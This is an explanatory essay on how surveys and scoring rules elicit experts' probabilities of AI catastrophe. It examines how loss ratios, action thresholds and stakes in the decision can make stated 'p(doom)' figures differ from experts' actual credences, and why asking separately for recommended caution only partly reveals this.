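# Asking AI experts for risk probabilities and for recommended caution as separate questions

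## Why a stated probability of AI catastrophe may not be a pure forecast

AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters regularly estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)". By catastrophe they usually mean human extinction or the deaths of millions of people. These estimates are forecasts, but experts also state them to people who may act on them. An expert who cares what those people do might let that concern affect the number, knowingly or not. Some surveys and forecasting tournaments also ask the same experts how much caution, money or delay they would recommend. Asking both questions offers a possible check on the probabilities.

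### Numbers, advice, and both at once

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the same post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced, Hubinger also warned that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. Nanda called that figure "ridiculously high", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers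 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That phrase is a judgement about how much risk anyone should accept, and Nanda gave it alongside the forecast.

Other warnings include no number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement mentions "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, but does not estimate its size. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said in a single sentence that he did not know his own probability of literal extinction and that the current pace was terrifying. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's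 human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control.

A few surveys ask about risk and caution separately. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. One question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Another asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both, 61% (about 34 people) put the risk at or above the level they thought society should accept, though the press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes this to "a majority of national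 security experts". The survey's foreword describes how the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate in 1942 the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Compton's estimate was separate from his decision, but the two are hard to distinguish in Nanda's remark.

### What a person believes, says and advises

Suppose a doctor finds a lump and thinks there is about a 5% chance that it is cancer. That 5% is her **credence**, the probability she actually assigns. She tells the patient the chance is 10%, because she has seen people skip the biopsy after hearing a smaller number. That 10% is her **reported probability**, the number she gives when someone asks. Her **recommendation**, what she says should be done, is to have the biopsy.

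She did not need the inflated number to justify a biopsy, because she would have advised one even at 5%. She faces an **asymmetric loss**, meaning that one kind of error does far more harm than the opposite error. A missed tumour can kill the patient, while a needless biopsy takes an afternoon and causes some soreness. The same applies to storm warnings. A coastal town loses a weekend's trade if it evacuates and the storm turns away, but it may lose people if it stays put and the storm hits.

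An **action threshold** is the lowest probability at which a person thinks a given precaution is worth taking. Many people would carry an umbrella if the chance of rain were 30%, but few would call off an outdoor wedding. The threshold therefore depends on both the person and the precaution, and it is lower when the precaution is easy to take. The term also covers the level above which someone finds a risk unacceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use "risk threshold" in this second sense, to mean the exposure to risk that a society or an individual is willing to withstand. They trace the accepted thresholds for safety-critical systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and note that governments have yet to agree on any for AI.

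The doctor's "one in ten" is a loss-driven report, because the consequences of being wrong led her to state a number above her credence. She did this on purpose, but a person could do it without noticing, by choosing the higher of two figures that both feel about right because the lower one feels irresponsible. Her patient hears only "one in ten" and "have the biopsy", which a doctor whose honest credence was 10% would also have said.

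### Why advice is a poor guide to belief

Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still give opposite advice. Suppose both put it at 10%. One thinks a pause in development would be a modest sacrifice, while the other thinks it would hand the lead to a rival state without reducing the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the Trump administration's similar position that slowing down is itself a threat because China will not pause. Someone who reasons this way could accept Hubinger's figure and still oppose a slowdown.

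Experts who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about which precaution would work. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". *Pacing the Frontier* asks for shared tools instead, arguing that competition discourages each company from slowing alone.

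The reverse case, in which people with very different expectations give similar advice, is at least as common. In November 2025, five writers published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of them expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The other two, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expect something closer to the gradual effects of earlier technologies. All five favour transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They disagree about the speed and size of the change and don't express that disagreement as a single probability of catastrophe, but this kind of disagreement leads to very different probabilities.

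Something similar may be happening among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind wrote that if AI really is going to be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it. The two comments seem to express different levels of alarm, though neither gives a number, so any inference about their credences is loose. Both signed a modest request, for the option to slow down later, which a person could support whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 60%.

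A low probability can also justify a strong warning. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* discusses commentators who predicted, early in the coronavirus outbreak, that it probably would not be a disaster. It argues that even if 10% was the right figure at the time, a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been the headline. On that view, someone who put the chance at 10% should have written much the same article as someone who put it at 80%.

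In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. These figures show how many people are past their own threshold for recommending a given response, but they don't show where those thresholds lie or how far past them anyone is.

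### The case for overstating and the case for understating

First, experts may state a higher probability than they believe, because failing to warn of extinction would be much worse than raising a false alarm. A researcher who privately thinks the risk is 3%, but expects listeners to ignore that figure, has a reason to say 10%. This motive is public-spirited, unlike the one that critics of AI companies usually allege. According to Axios, those critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents.

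Employees reject the commercial explanation, some of them angrily. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would burn his equity in the company for a 1% higher chance of surviving. If he means it, greed is a poor explanation of what he says, and the public-spirited motive is more plausible. But someone who values a 1% improvement that highly also has a strong reason to want the warning heard, so sincere fear does not guarantee that a stated probability is accurate.

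Experts may instead state a lower probability than they believe, because sounding alarmist could hurt their careers. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in July that the builders of these systems say bluntly in private what they say more carefully in public. In the Palisade videos, employees said that AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. A researcher at such a lab who believes the probability is 30% might say 10% to avoid trouble. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If Marks is right, the people journalists quote most often may be the ones who most understate their concern.

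None of this evidence is a measurement. Coxon's evidence is private conversation that outsiders cannot check, and the critics' evidence is a guess about motives. Arguments from motive are also too easy to make in either direction, because a safety researcher's career benefits if the risk is high and a developer's if it is low. They indicate where a distortion might be, but not how large it is.

In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant cites a survey in which half of the respondents gave a 10% or greater chance of existential catastrophe, and remarks that machine-learning researchers sound far less worried than that in public. This gap could mean that researchers understate the risk in public, or that they overstate it on questionnaires, where a high number has no downside for them and might do some good. Another explanation, raised in a reply,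 is that worried researchers may be more likely to take the survey. The same researcher could also understate the risk to a journalist and overstate it on an anonymous form.

Some odd-looking probabilities have nothing to do with either pressure. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who uses it that way hardly has a forecast to raise or lower. The event being forecast can also change when others report the number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates this as a 25% chance of human extinction, and contrasts it with an expert panel that put an AI-related catastrophe at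 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Part of that gap may come from people answering different questions. Some critics fault the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for example, objects to how a 2023 survey of AI researchers framed its question about extinction.

### Counting caution twice

Whether a stated probability already includes some caution matters most to the person who has to use it. Suppose someone sets the kitchen clock ten minutes fast so that nobody in the household misses the train. A guest who doesn't know this leaves ten minutes early by that clock, to be safe, and spends twenty extra minutes on the platform. Both precautions were sensible, but the guest wasted time because they didn't know about the first one.

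An official who reads expert probabilities of catastrophe may count the severity of the outcome twice. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People tolerate so little risk of a plane crash because crashes are terrible, so the threshold already includes caution. If an expert has also raised a probability because extinction is terrible, an official who compares that probability with an aviation-style limit applies the same caution twice. The 61% in the national security survey is open to the same doubt. A respondent who dreads a catastrophe might choose a higher range for its likelihood and a lower one for the risk society should accept, and both choices make it easier for the first to exceed the second.

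Lowering every expert's probability would not reliably correct for exaggeration. It would make an accurate estimate too low, and it would make an estimate that is already too low even worse, as Coxon's account would imply for the senior researchers. An official can correct an estimate only by knowing which way it was shifted and by how much, and can't learn either from the number alone.

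## What two answers can and cannot reveal in theory

Suppose an expert expects people to blame her for giving too low a probability if a catastrophe happens, and too high a probability if none does. A simple model of that blame lets us calculate how far the probability she reports to limit it will be from the one she believes. The model also explains why her recommended level of caution doesn't reveal this difference, and what further answer might.

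### How costs move a reported probability

Let p be the expert's credence and r the probability she reports. If the catastrophe happens, her penalty is a(1 − r)², which grows as r falls. If it doesn't happen, her penalty is b·r², which grows as r rises. The **loss ratio**, a/b, is the loss from a missed catastrophe divided by the loss from a false alarm. These losses can be her own or the harm she expects other people to suffer if her number misleads them.

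She doesn't know in advance which penalty she will face, so she weights each by her credence. Her expected penalty is

p·a(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·b·r²

Raising r reduces the expected penalty for a missed catastrophe and increases the expected penalty for a false alarm. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at ap(1 − r) = b(1 − p)r. Solving for r gives her best report:

r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

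If a equals b, the best report is simply p, so she has no reason to say anything but her credence. For other values the formula is easier to read in odds, where 20% becomes 1 to 4. The odds of her report are the odds of her credence multiplied by a/b. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, a step that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) includes as a proposition in its work on medical prediction:

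log-odds of r = log-odds of p + ln(a/b)

The **log-odds** of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a given loss ratio moves every report the same distance from the underlying credence, though the distance in percentage points varies. A loss ratio of 4 turns a credence of 1% into a report of about 4%, and a credence of 50% into a report of 80%. The doctor who believed 5% and told her patient 10% behaved as if her loss ratio were about 2.1.

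A loss ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so it pushes reports down. The lab researcher who believes 30% but says 10% is acting as if sounding alarmist were almost four times as bad as failing to warn. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) illustrates a similar reversal with a worked example about the price of a used Volvo. A mechanic values the car at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. A buyer and a seller both know these valuations and trust the mechanic to the same degree, but the buyer, who fears overpaying, estimates the true price at $2,025, while the seller, who fears letting the car go too cheaply, estimates it at $2,275.

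The formula holds for a whole family of **proper scoring rules**, which are reward formulas, such as squared error, under which stating one's credence gives the best expected score. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved that all the rules in this family lead to the same report when missed cases and false alarms carry unequal weights. They also trained image-recognition models to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays. With equal weights, the models' scores matched the actual rate of pneumonia. With a weight of 0.99 on missed cases, a loss ratio of 99, the scores were far too high, by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. Running the formula backwards recovered accurate probabilities. Caplin and colleagues could make this correction because they had chosen the weight themselves, but nobody knows an AI researcher's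 loss ratio.

### How the same costs set the action threshold

Now suppose the expert has to choose whether to take a precaution, and suppose for simplicity that it would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Skipping it costs a if the catastrophe was coming. Taking it wastes b if the catastrophe wasn't coming. On average, then, skipping costs pa and taking costs (1 − p)b. The precaution is worth taking when pa is larger, which happens when p is above

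t = b / (a + b)

This is her action threshold, the loss from a false alarm as a share of the combined loss from both errors. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines the same share for software that sorts cases into two classes. The medical version goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with a and H with b gives the formula above.

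The odds of the threshold are b/a, the loss ratio upside down. The equation for the report can therefore do without the costs:

log-odds of r = log-odds of p − log-odds of t

If an expert applies the full loss ratio for a precaution to her reported probability, the report reaches 50% exactly when her credence reaches the threshold for taking that precaution. The report is above 50% only if her own beliefs would lead her to take it. So an expert who sincerely recommends a precaution but reports 10% cannot have applied the full loss ratio for that precaution to her report.

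The experts may have applied part of their loss ratio to the probabilities they stated, as the doctor did. She would advise a biopsy at 5%, which implies a loss ratio of at least 19, but the odds she told the patient were only 2.1 times her own estimate. The consequences that affect what people say can differ from those that affect what they would do. For instance, a doctor who exaggerates may lose a patient's trust, which isn't a consequence of the biopsy.

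### Counting the same costs twice

An expert whose loss ratio is 19 has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Suppose her credence is 2% and she reports by the formula. Her odds are 2 to 98, and multiplying by 19 makes them 38 to 98, a probability of about 28%. An official who shares her values, and so also uses a 5% threshold, reads 28% and orders the precaution.

That decision is wrong by the expert's own beliefs. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed catastrophe does 19, so skipping the precaution has an expected harm of 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, while taking it has an expected harm of 0.98. The expert had already included the 19-to-1 ratio in her 28%, and the official applied it again. The official should have compared her 28% with 50% to reach the decision she would have made.

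This official will act whenever the expert reports more than 5%, which the expert does at any credence above 1 in 362, or about 0.28%. Together they behave like someone with a loss ratio of 361, which is 19 squared. Understatement causes the opposite mistake. If a researcher believes the risk is 10% but divides the odds by four, they report 2.7%. An official with a 5% threshold then does nothing, although the researcher's credence is twice that threshold.

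Something close to the cautious version happened when the United States regulated cancer-causing chemicals. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how risk assessors at the Environmental Protection Agency chose high-side assumptions about emissions, exposure and the harm per dose. The assessors usually gave policy makers only a "plausible upper bound", which regulators then weighed against the cost of controls. Most policy makers knew that the estimates were cautious, but far fewer knew how much the caution had compounded. If assessors double each of five independent factors, the final estimate is 32 times too high.

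Nichols and Zeckhauser were at least as worried that assessors would exaggerate some risks more than others. When that happens, regulators spend heavily on small dangers and tolerate larger ones, and the public may end up less safe. A government that compares AI with pandemics or nuclear war could make the same mistake if experts in one field shift their probabilities more than experts in another.

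A text published by the National Academies defends cautious estimates on the grounds that uncertainty makes some errors inevitable, and that it is right to prefer errors that waste money to errors that lead to deaths. That is a good reason for caution somewhere in the process, but a low threshold for action already provides that caution.

### Why one pair of answers fits many experts

Real precautions are rarely certain to work, and they usually cost something whether or not the danger exists. Suppose a precaution costs C, removes a fraction e of the risk, and guards against a catastrophe whose harm is L. It is worth taking when p·e·L is greater than C, so the threshold for the credence p becomes C/(eL). Djulbegovic and colleagues give a medical formula of the same form, and add a weight for how much the patient minds the side effects compared with the disease. A recommendation therefore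 depends on the credence, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a false alarm, what the precaution costs, and how well it works.

Two hypothetical experts, Ines and Tomas, both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and recommend a one-year pause in training the largest models.

Ines believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% and says so. She thinks a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the pause, but expects the pause to remove only 5% of the risk. She therefore favors the pause if the risk is above 1/(0.05 × 200), or 10%, so she recommends it. Her advice depends on her strong aversion to catastrophe. If she thought a catastrophe only 80 times as bad as the pause, her threshold would be 25% and she would oppose it.

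Tomas believes the risk is 3%. He thinks failing to warn would be eight times as bad as raising a false alarm, so he multiplies the odds by eight and reports 20%. He thinks a catastrophe would be only 80 times as bad as the pause, but he expects the pause to halve the risk. His threshold for recommending the pause is 1/(0.5 × 80), or 2.5%, so he recommends it too. A researcher who has only their answers to the two questions cannot tell Ines from Tomas, although one credence is almost seven times the other.

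This is an **identification problem**, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind, such as answers from a thousand experts instead of two, would not separate them. Finding that experts who report higher probabilities also recommend more caution would not help either. Honest experts would produce that pattern because those with higher credences have more reason to act. Loss-driven experts with identical credences would also produce it, because those with higher loss ratios would both report higher probabilities and recommend more caution.

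Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes the same difficulty in economics. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. Manski combined two possible sets of preferences, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three possible beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, including two in which the proposer is selfish.

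Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from their choices. AI surveys already do this. The remedy works if people report their credences, which Manski assumes for most of the article. With AI catastrophe, whether the stated probabilities match people's credences is in doubt.

Economists can sometimes learn more by comparing forecasts with what happened. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, each with at least 20 quarters of predictions. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. Close to 30% of the forecasters failed a test of rational forecasting that treated errors in both directions as equally bad. When the test allowed one direction to be worse, about 5% failed, which is what chance alone would produce. Most of the forecasters behaved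 as if predicting too much growth was the worse mistake, and it had to be only modestly worse to explain the bias. Elliott and colleagues caution, though, that a test on such short records could easily miss irrationality.

The survey behind those data never told participants what their forecasts were for. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that users sometimes presume that forecasters report the average of their beliefs, which for a yes-or-no event would be the credence. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) developed a way to estimate from forecasts and outcomes what forecasters were reporting instead. A long record can reveal how lopsided the forecasts are, but they concluded that it cannot reveal the exact penalties a forecaster has in mind, because many penalties lead to the same forecast. For a yes-or-no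 event, one of the lopsided averages they consider, the expectile, equals the loss-driven report. But all these methods need many forecasts and many outcomes, and nobody can collect such a record for human extinction.

### What a third answer adds

Researchers can instead ask each expert for an action threshold, separately from the probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues came close to this with their question about acceptable risk. In the simple model, the loss ratio can be calculated from the threshold, whose odds are b/a. Researchers can then check whether experts with lower thresholds report higher probabilities.

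The table shows three invented experts who all have a credence of 2% but different thresholds. It gives the probability each would report if they were honest, if they shifted the log-odds by half of ln(a/b), and if they shifted the log-odds by the full ln(a/b).

| Action threshold | Loss ratio | Honest report | Half-shifted report | Fully loss-driven report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
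| 5% | 19 | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 4% | 8% |

A researcher could plot the log-odds of the reports against the log-odds of the thresholds and fit a straight line. Its slope is 0 if the experts are honest. If they are fully loss-driven, the slope is −1, because each decrease in the log-odds of the threshold produces an equal increase in the log-odds of the report. The half-shifted reports give a slope of −0.5.

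Real experts have different credences, which scatter the points around the line. With enough experts, the scatter averages out, as long as people with low thresholds don't tend to have higher or lower credences than everyone else. The slope test depends on this assumption, and the three answers alone cannot confirm it.

The slope also doesn't show exaggeration that all experts share. If every expert doubled the odds before answering, whatever their threshold, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. A flat line is therefore evidence that experts don't adjust their reported probabilities to fit their own loss ratios, but it would also appear if the whole profession shared a habit of overstating or understating the risk.

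### What can spoil the slope test

Worry is the most serious problem because it can affect both answers. Suppose two experts answer honestly. The calm one has a credence of 2% and a threshold of 20%, while the worried one has a credence of 10% and a threshold of 2%. The line through their answers has a slope of about −0.7, which a researcher could easily mistake for strongly loss-driven reporting. The worried expert may have become more cautious after studying the technical evidence more closely, or may simply be an anxious person.

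Fear can also change what a person believes. Weber suggests that people start from a best guess and then imagine other values, and that fear of underestimating a bad outcome makes them imagine more values above the guess than below it. They may sincerely believe the higher estimate that results, but the stakes have still raised it, and the slope is the same as if they had exaggerated on purpose. An official who applies a low threshold to that estimate still counts the stakes twice. The distinction matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a promise of anonymity might stop deliberate exaggeration but would do little about fear.

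People may also choose a threshold to fit advice they have already given. After reporting 10%, a supporter of a pause has a reason to name a threshold below 10%, and an opponent has a reason to name one above it. If every supporter sets the odds of the threshold at half the odds of the report, the slope among supporters is exactly +1 whatever they believe, which would hide even fully loss-driven reporting.

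Careless or rounded answers bring the slope closer to zero. If half of the variation in stated thresholds (measured in log-odds) is random noise, fully loss-driven reports produce a slope of −0.5 instead of −1. Thresholds for AI catastrophe are probably noisy, because few people have had to name one. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to give a figure, and the others chose from ranges. The options were also not in random order, so respondents who tended to pick from the same part of a list could have created a link between the two answers that had nothing to do with risk.

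A stated threshold may not reflect the loss ratio at all. Someone might name a low threshold for a pause because they expect a pause to work well or do little harm, not because they unusually dread catastrophe. Even in medicine, where the losses are better known, Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors use in practice often differ from those the classic formula gives. If the thresholds vary for reasons unrelated to the losses that shape reports, the slope moves towards 0 and makes the reports look more honest than they are.

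### What one expert's answers can show

When a person reports a high probability and also recommends strong precautions, as Ines and Tomas both did, the recommendation doesn't confirm the probability. A mismatch can be more informative. If someone reports 30% but opposes a pause, they probably didn't inflate the number to win support for a pause, though they might have done so to win support for something else. If someone reports 0.5% and still wants a pause, they probably didn't exaggerate the risk. They may think a pause has few downsides or the catastrophe would be immense, or they may have reported a lower probability than they believe.

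A mismatch between an expert's reported probability and her advice is easier to interpret if she also gives the probability above which the same precaution would be justified. Suppose an expert reports 28%, says a pause would be justified above 5%, and advises against one. A loss-driven expert with a credence of 2% would give these answers if she shifted her reported probability but gave her advice sincerely. Doubts about whether a pause would work can't explain the mismatch, because she should have allowed for them when she chose the 5%. She may have misunderstood a question, or she may object to pauses for reasons unrelated to risk. If an expert instead reports 2%, gives a threshold of 5% and recommends the pause, she may have understated the risk, or she may want the pause for its other benefits.

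If the expert reports 28%, gives a threshold of 5% and recommends the pause, her three answers are consistent. Her credence might be 28%, or it might be 10% and she multiplied the odds by about 3.5 when reporting it. If her advice and threshold are sincere, an official who pauses because she reported 28% makes the choice she would have made, since both credences are above 5%. The exaggeration would matter if the official were setting a budget in proportion to the risk, because a 28% risk would justify almost three times as much spending as a 10% risk.

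## Incentives when the expert cares what is decided

Researchers who want honest probabilities often pay experts for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. The argument that a large enough payment should outweigh any other reason to misreport assumes that the expert has nothing else to gain or lose. An expert on AI risk also cares whether a catastrophe happens and what governments do about the risk, and either interest can undo the incentive to report honestly.

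### A stake in the event

Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied three ways of using money to elicit an expert's probability: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the expert however rich she is, all three reveal her credence. Most people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer, and for them honest answers depend on the **no-stakes condition**, under which the expert neither gains nor loses from the event apart from the payment. When this condition holds, the lottery still reveals her credence, and the other two methods come closer to it as the payments shrink towards zero. When it fails, all three methods can misstate her credence.

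The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that small payments were enough to avoid the problem. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that small payments are not enough unless the expert's other wealth is also independent of the event. Suppose a farmer puts the chance of drought at 20%, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a drought year. She can use the scoring rule as a kind of crop insurance by reporting a higher chance of drought, so that she receives more of her pay when she needs it. Under a quadratic score with small payments, her best report has twice the odds of her credence, so 1 to 4 becomes 2 to 4, or 33%, and halving the payments doesn't change this. The formula is the same as for a loss-driven report, with the relative value of a dollar in place of the loss ratio.

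Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the opposite case. Their subjects estimated the chances of various results from rolling two ten-sided dice, and some would receive a bonus if the result they were estimating occurred. Those subjects reported lower probabilities, as the theory predicts for people who value a dollar less when they are richer. Raising the payments for accuracy increased the bias.

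Risk aversion can distort reports even when the expert has no stake in the decision. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the quadratic scoring rule is not proper for a risk-averse analyst. Armantier and Treich proved that all the standard rules pull a risk-averse expert's reports towards 50%, which raises the reported probability of an unlikely event.

### A trigger at 5%

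An expert who cares what is decided may misreport her probability, even if she values every dollar equally, because her report can change the decision. Suppose an official will adopt a precaution if an expert reports a probability of 5% or more. The expert believes the probability is 2%, but she thinks the precaution is worthwhile at anything above 1%, so she has a reason to report at least 5%.

The expert reports a probability q and earns a quadratic score of 1 − (1 − q)² if the catastrophe happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If her credence is p, reporting q instead lowers her expected score by (q − p)². With a credence of 2%, her expected score is 0.9804 if she reports 2% and 0.9795 if she reports 5%, a difference of 0.0009. If a perfect score pays $1,000, the exaggeration costs her 90 cents on average. She will report 5% if the precaution is worth more than that to her.

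Larger payments are an expensive remedy. If an expert would give $10,000 to see the precaution adopted, the payment for a perfect score would have to exceed $11 million to keep her honest. Opponents of the precaution can understate the risk just as cheaply. An opponent whose credence is 8% loses about 96 cents by reporting 4.9%.

The expert has a motive to misreport only because her threshold for action, 1%, differs from the official's, 5%. If her credence were 0.5%, she wouldn't want the precaution, and if it were 7%, an honest report would secure it. She has a reason to exaggerate only when her credence is between the two thresholds. Asking experts for their thresholds can therefore show who might have such a reason, as long as they report them honestly.

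### Paying the expert to be indifferent

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out which payments would remove such a motive. In the paper's example, a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, and otherwise hold it in the park. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to rent it. Boutilier proved that the mayor can guarantee that an honest forecast is best for him only by paying him a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. In the AI example, the official would deduct $10,000 from the expert's pay if the precaution went ahead.

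This works only if the official knows how much the expert values each decision. If the official knows each value only to within $2,000, the expert may still gain up to $2,000 by misreporting, even under the tighter of Boutilier's two bounds. Asking her for these values doesn't solve the problem, because she can understate them to reduce the deduction. She may also refuse to take part in a scheme that could leave her owing money.

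Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. Moving a ceremony indoors doesn't change the weather, but a precaution against AI catastrophe is supposed to change the risk. Suppose it would halve the risk from 2% to 1%. The expert's expected score is 0.9885 if she reports 5% and the official adopts the precaution, compared with 0.9804 if she reports honestly and the official doesn't adopt it. Exaggerating now earns her an extra $8.10, before counting the value she places on the precaution, because a quadratic score is higher on average when the outcome is easier to predict, and a 1% risk is easier to predict than a 2% risk.

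### Forecasts for each possible action

The official could instead ask for two probabilities, one with the precaution and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends scoring rules to such forecasts. But as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, because the other action is never taken.

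This creates a motive to mislead even for an expert who doesn't care which action the decision-maker takes. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. She agrees with the forecast for wind. The company pays her for improving the current forecast, and only for the option it chooses. If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change that forecast. If she says wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

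Chen and colleagues proved that a market gives experts the right incentives for every forecast only if the decision-maker might take any of the actions and the payment is larger for unlikely actions, in proportion to how unlikely they were. With a single expert, the same holds in almost every case. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more.

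The result assumes an expert who is neutral about risk and has no preference among the actions. Even if AI researchers met those conditions, a government would have to leave some chance of acting against the forecasts. If that chance were 1%, the government would have to multiply the score by 100 whenever it acted against them. Few governments would decide by lottery whether to halt the training of AI models.

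Later work avoids the lottery in other ways. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more experts compete for a fixed total, so the decision-maker can always choose the best action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists both as known repairs, along with Boutilier's payments. Each repair still needs something observable to score, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes stand-ins for long-run outcomes as elusive.

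### Asking for a recommendation as well

Chen and colleagues also considered asking a single expert to recommend an action. The company could offer her a percentage of its profits, which gives her a reason to recommend whatever she thinks will earn the most. They proved that payments of this general kind exist for a broad class of decision-makers, including anyone who wants the highest expected value. The company can then always follow the advice, with no lottery. The expert must again be neutral about risk and have no preferences about the choice itself.

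It is harder to pay an expert for both a recommendation and an accurate probability than for either alone. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) studied an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results to a decision-maker who always follows the advice. They proved that no payment can strictly reward her for an honest probability of each outcome without also giving her a reason to recommend the wrong action. This is because accurate forecasts earn more when results are more predictable. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another is certain to end badly. Under one version of the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

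Payments can still reward an expert for honestly stating the expected value of her recommendation, but that value may reveal little about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a government values a catastrophe at 0, slow and safe progress at 80, and fast and safe progress at 100. An expert who says a policy is worth 80 may be sure of slow and safe progress, or she may expect fast progress with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The government could work out her probability of catastrophe from the expected value only if there were just two possible outcomes.

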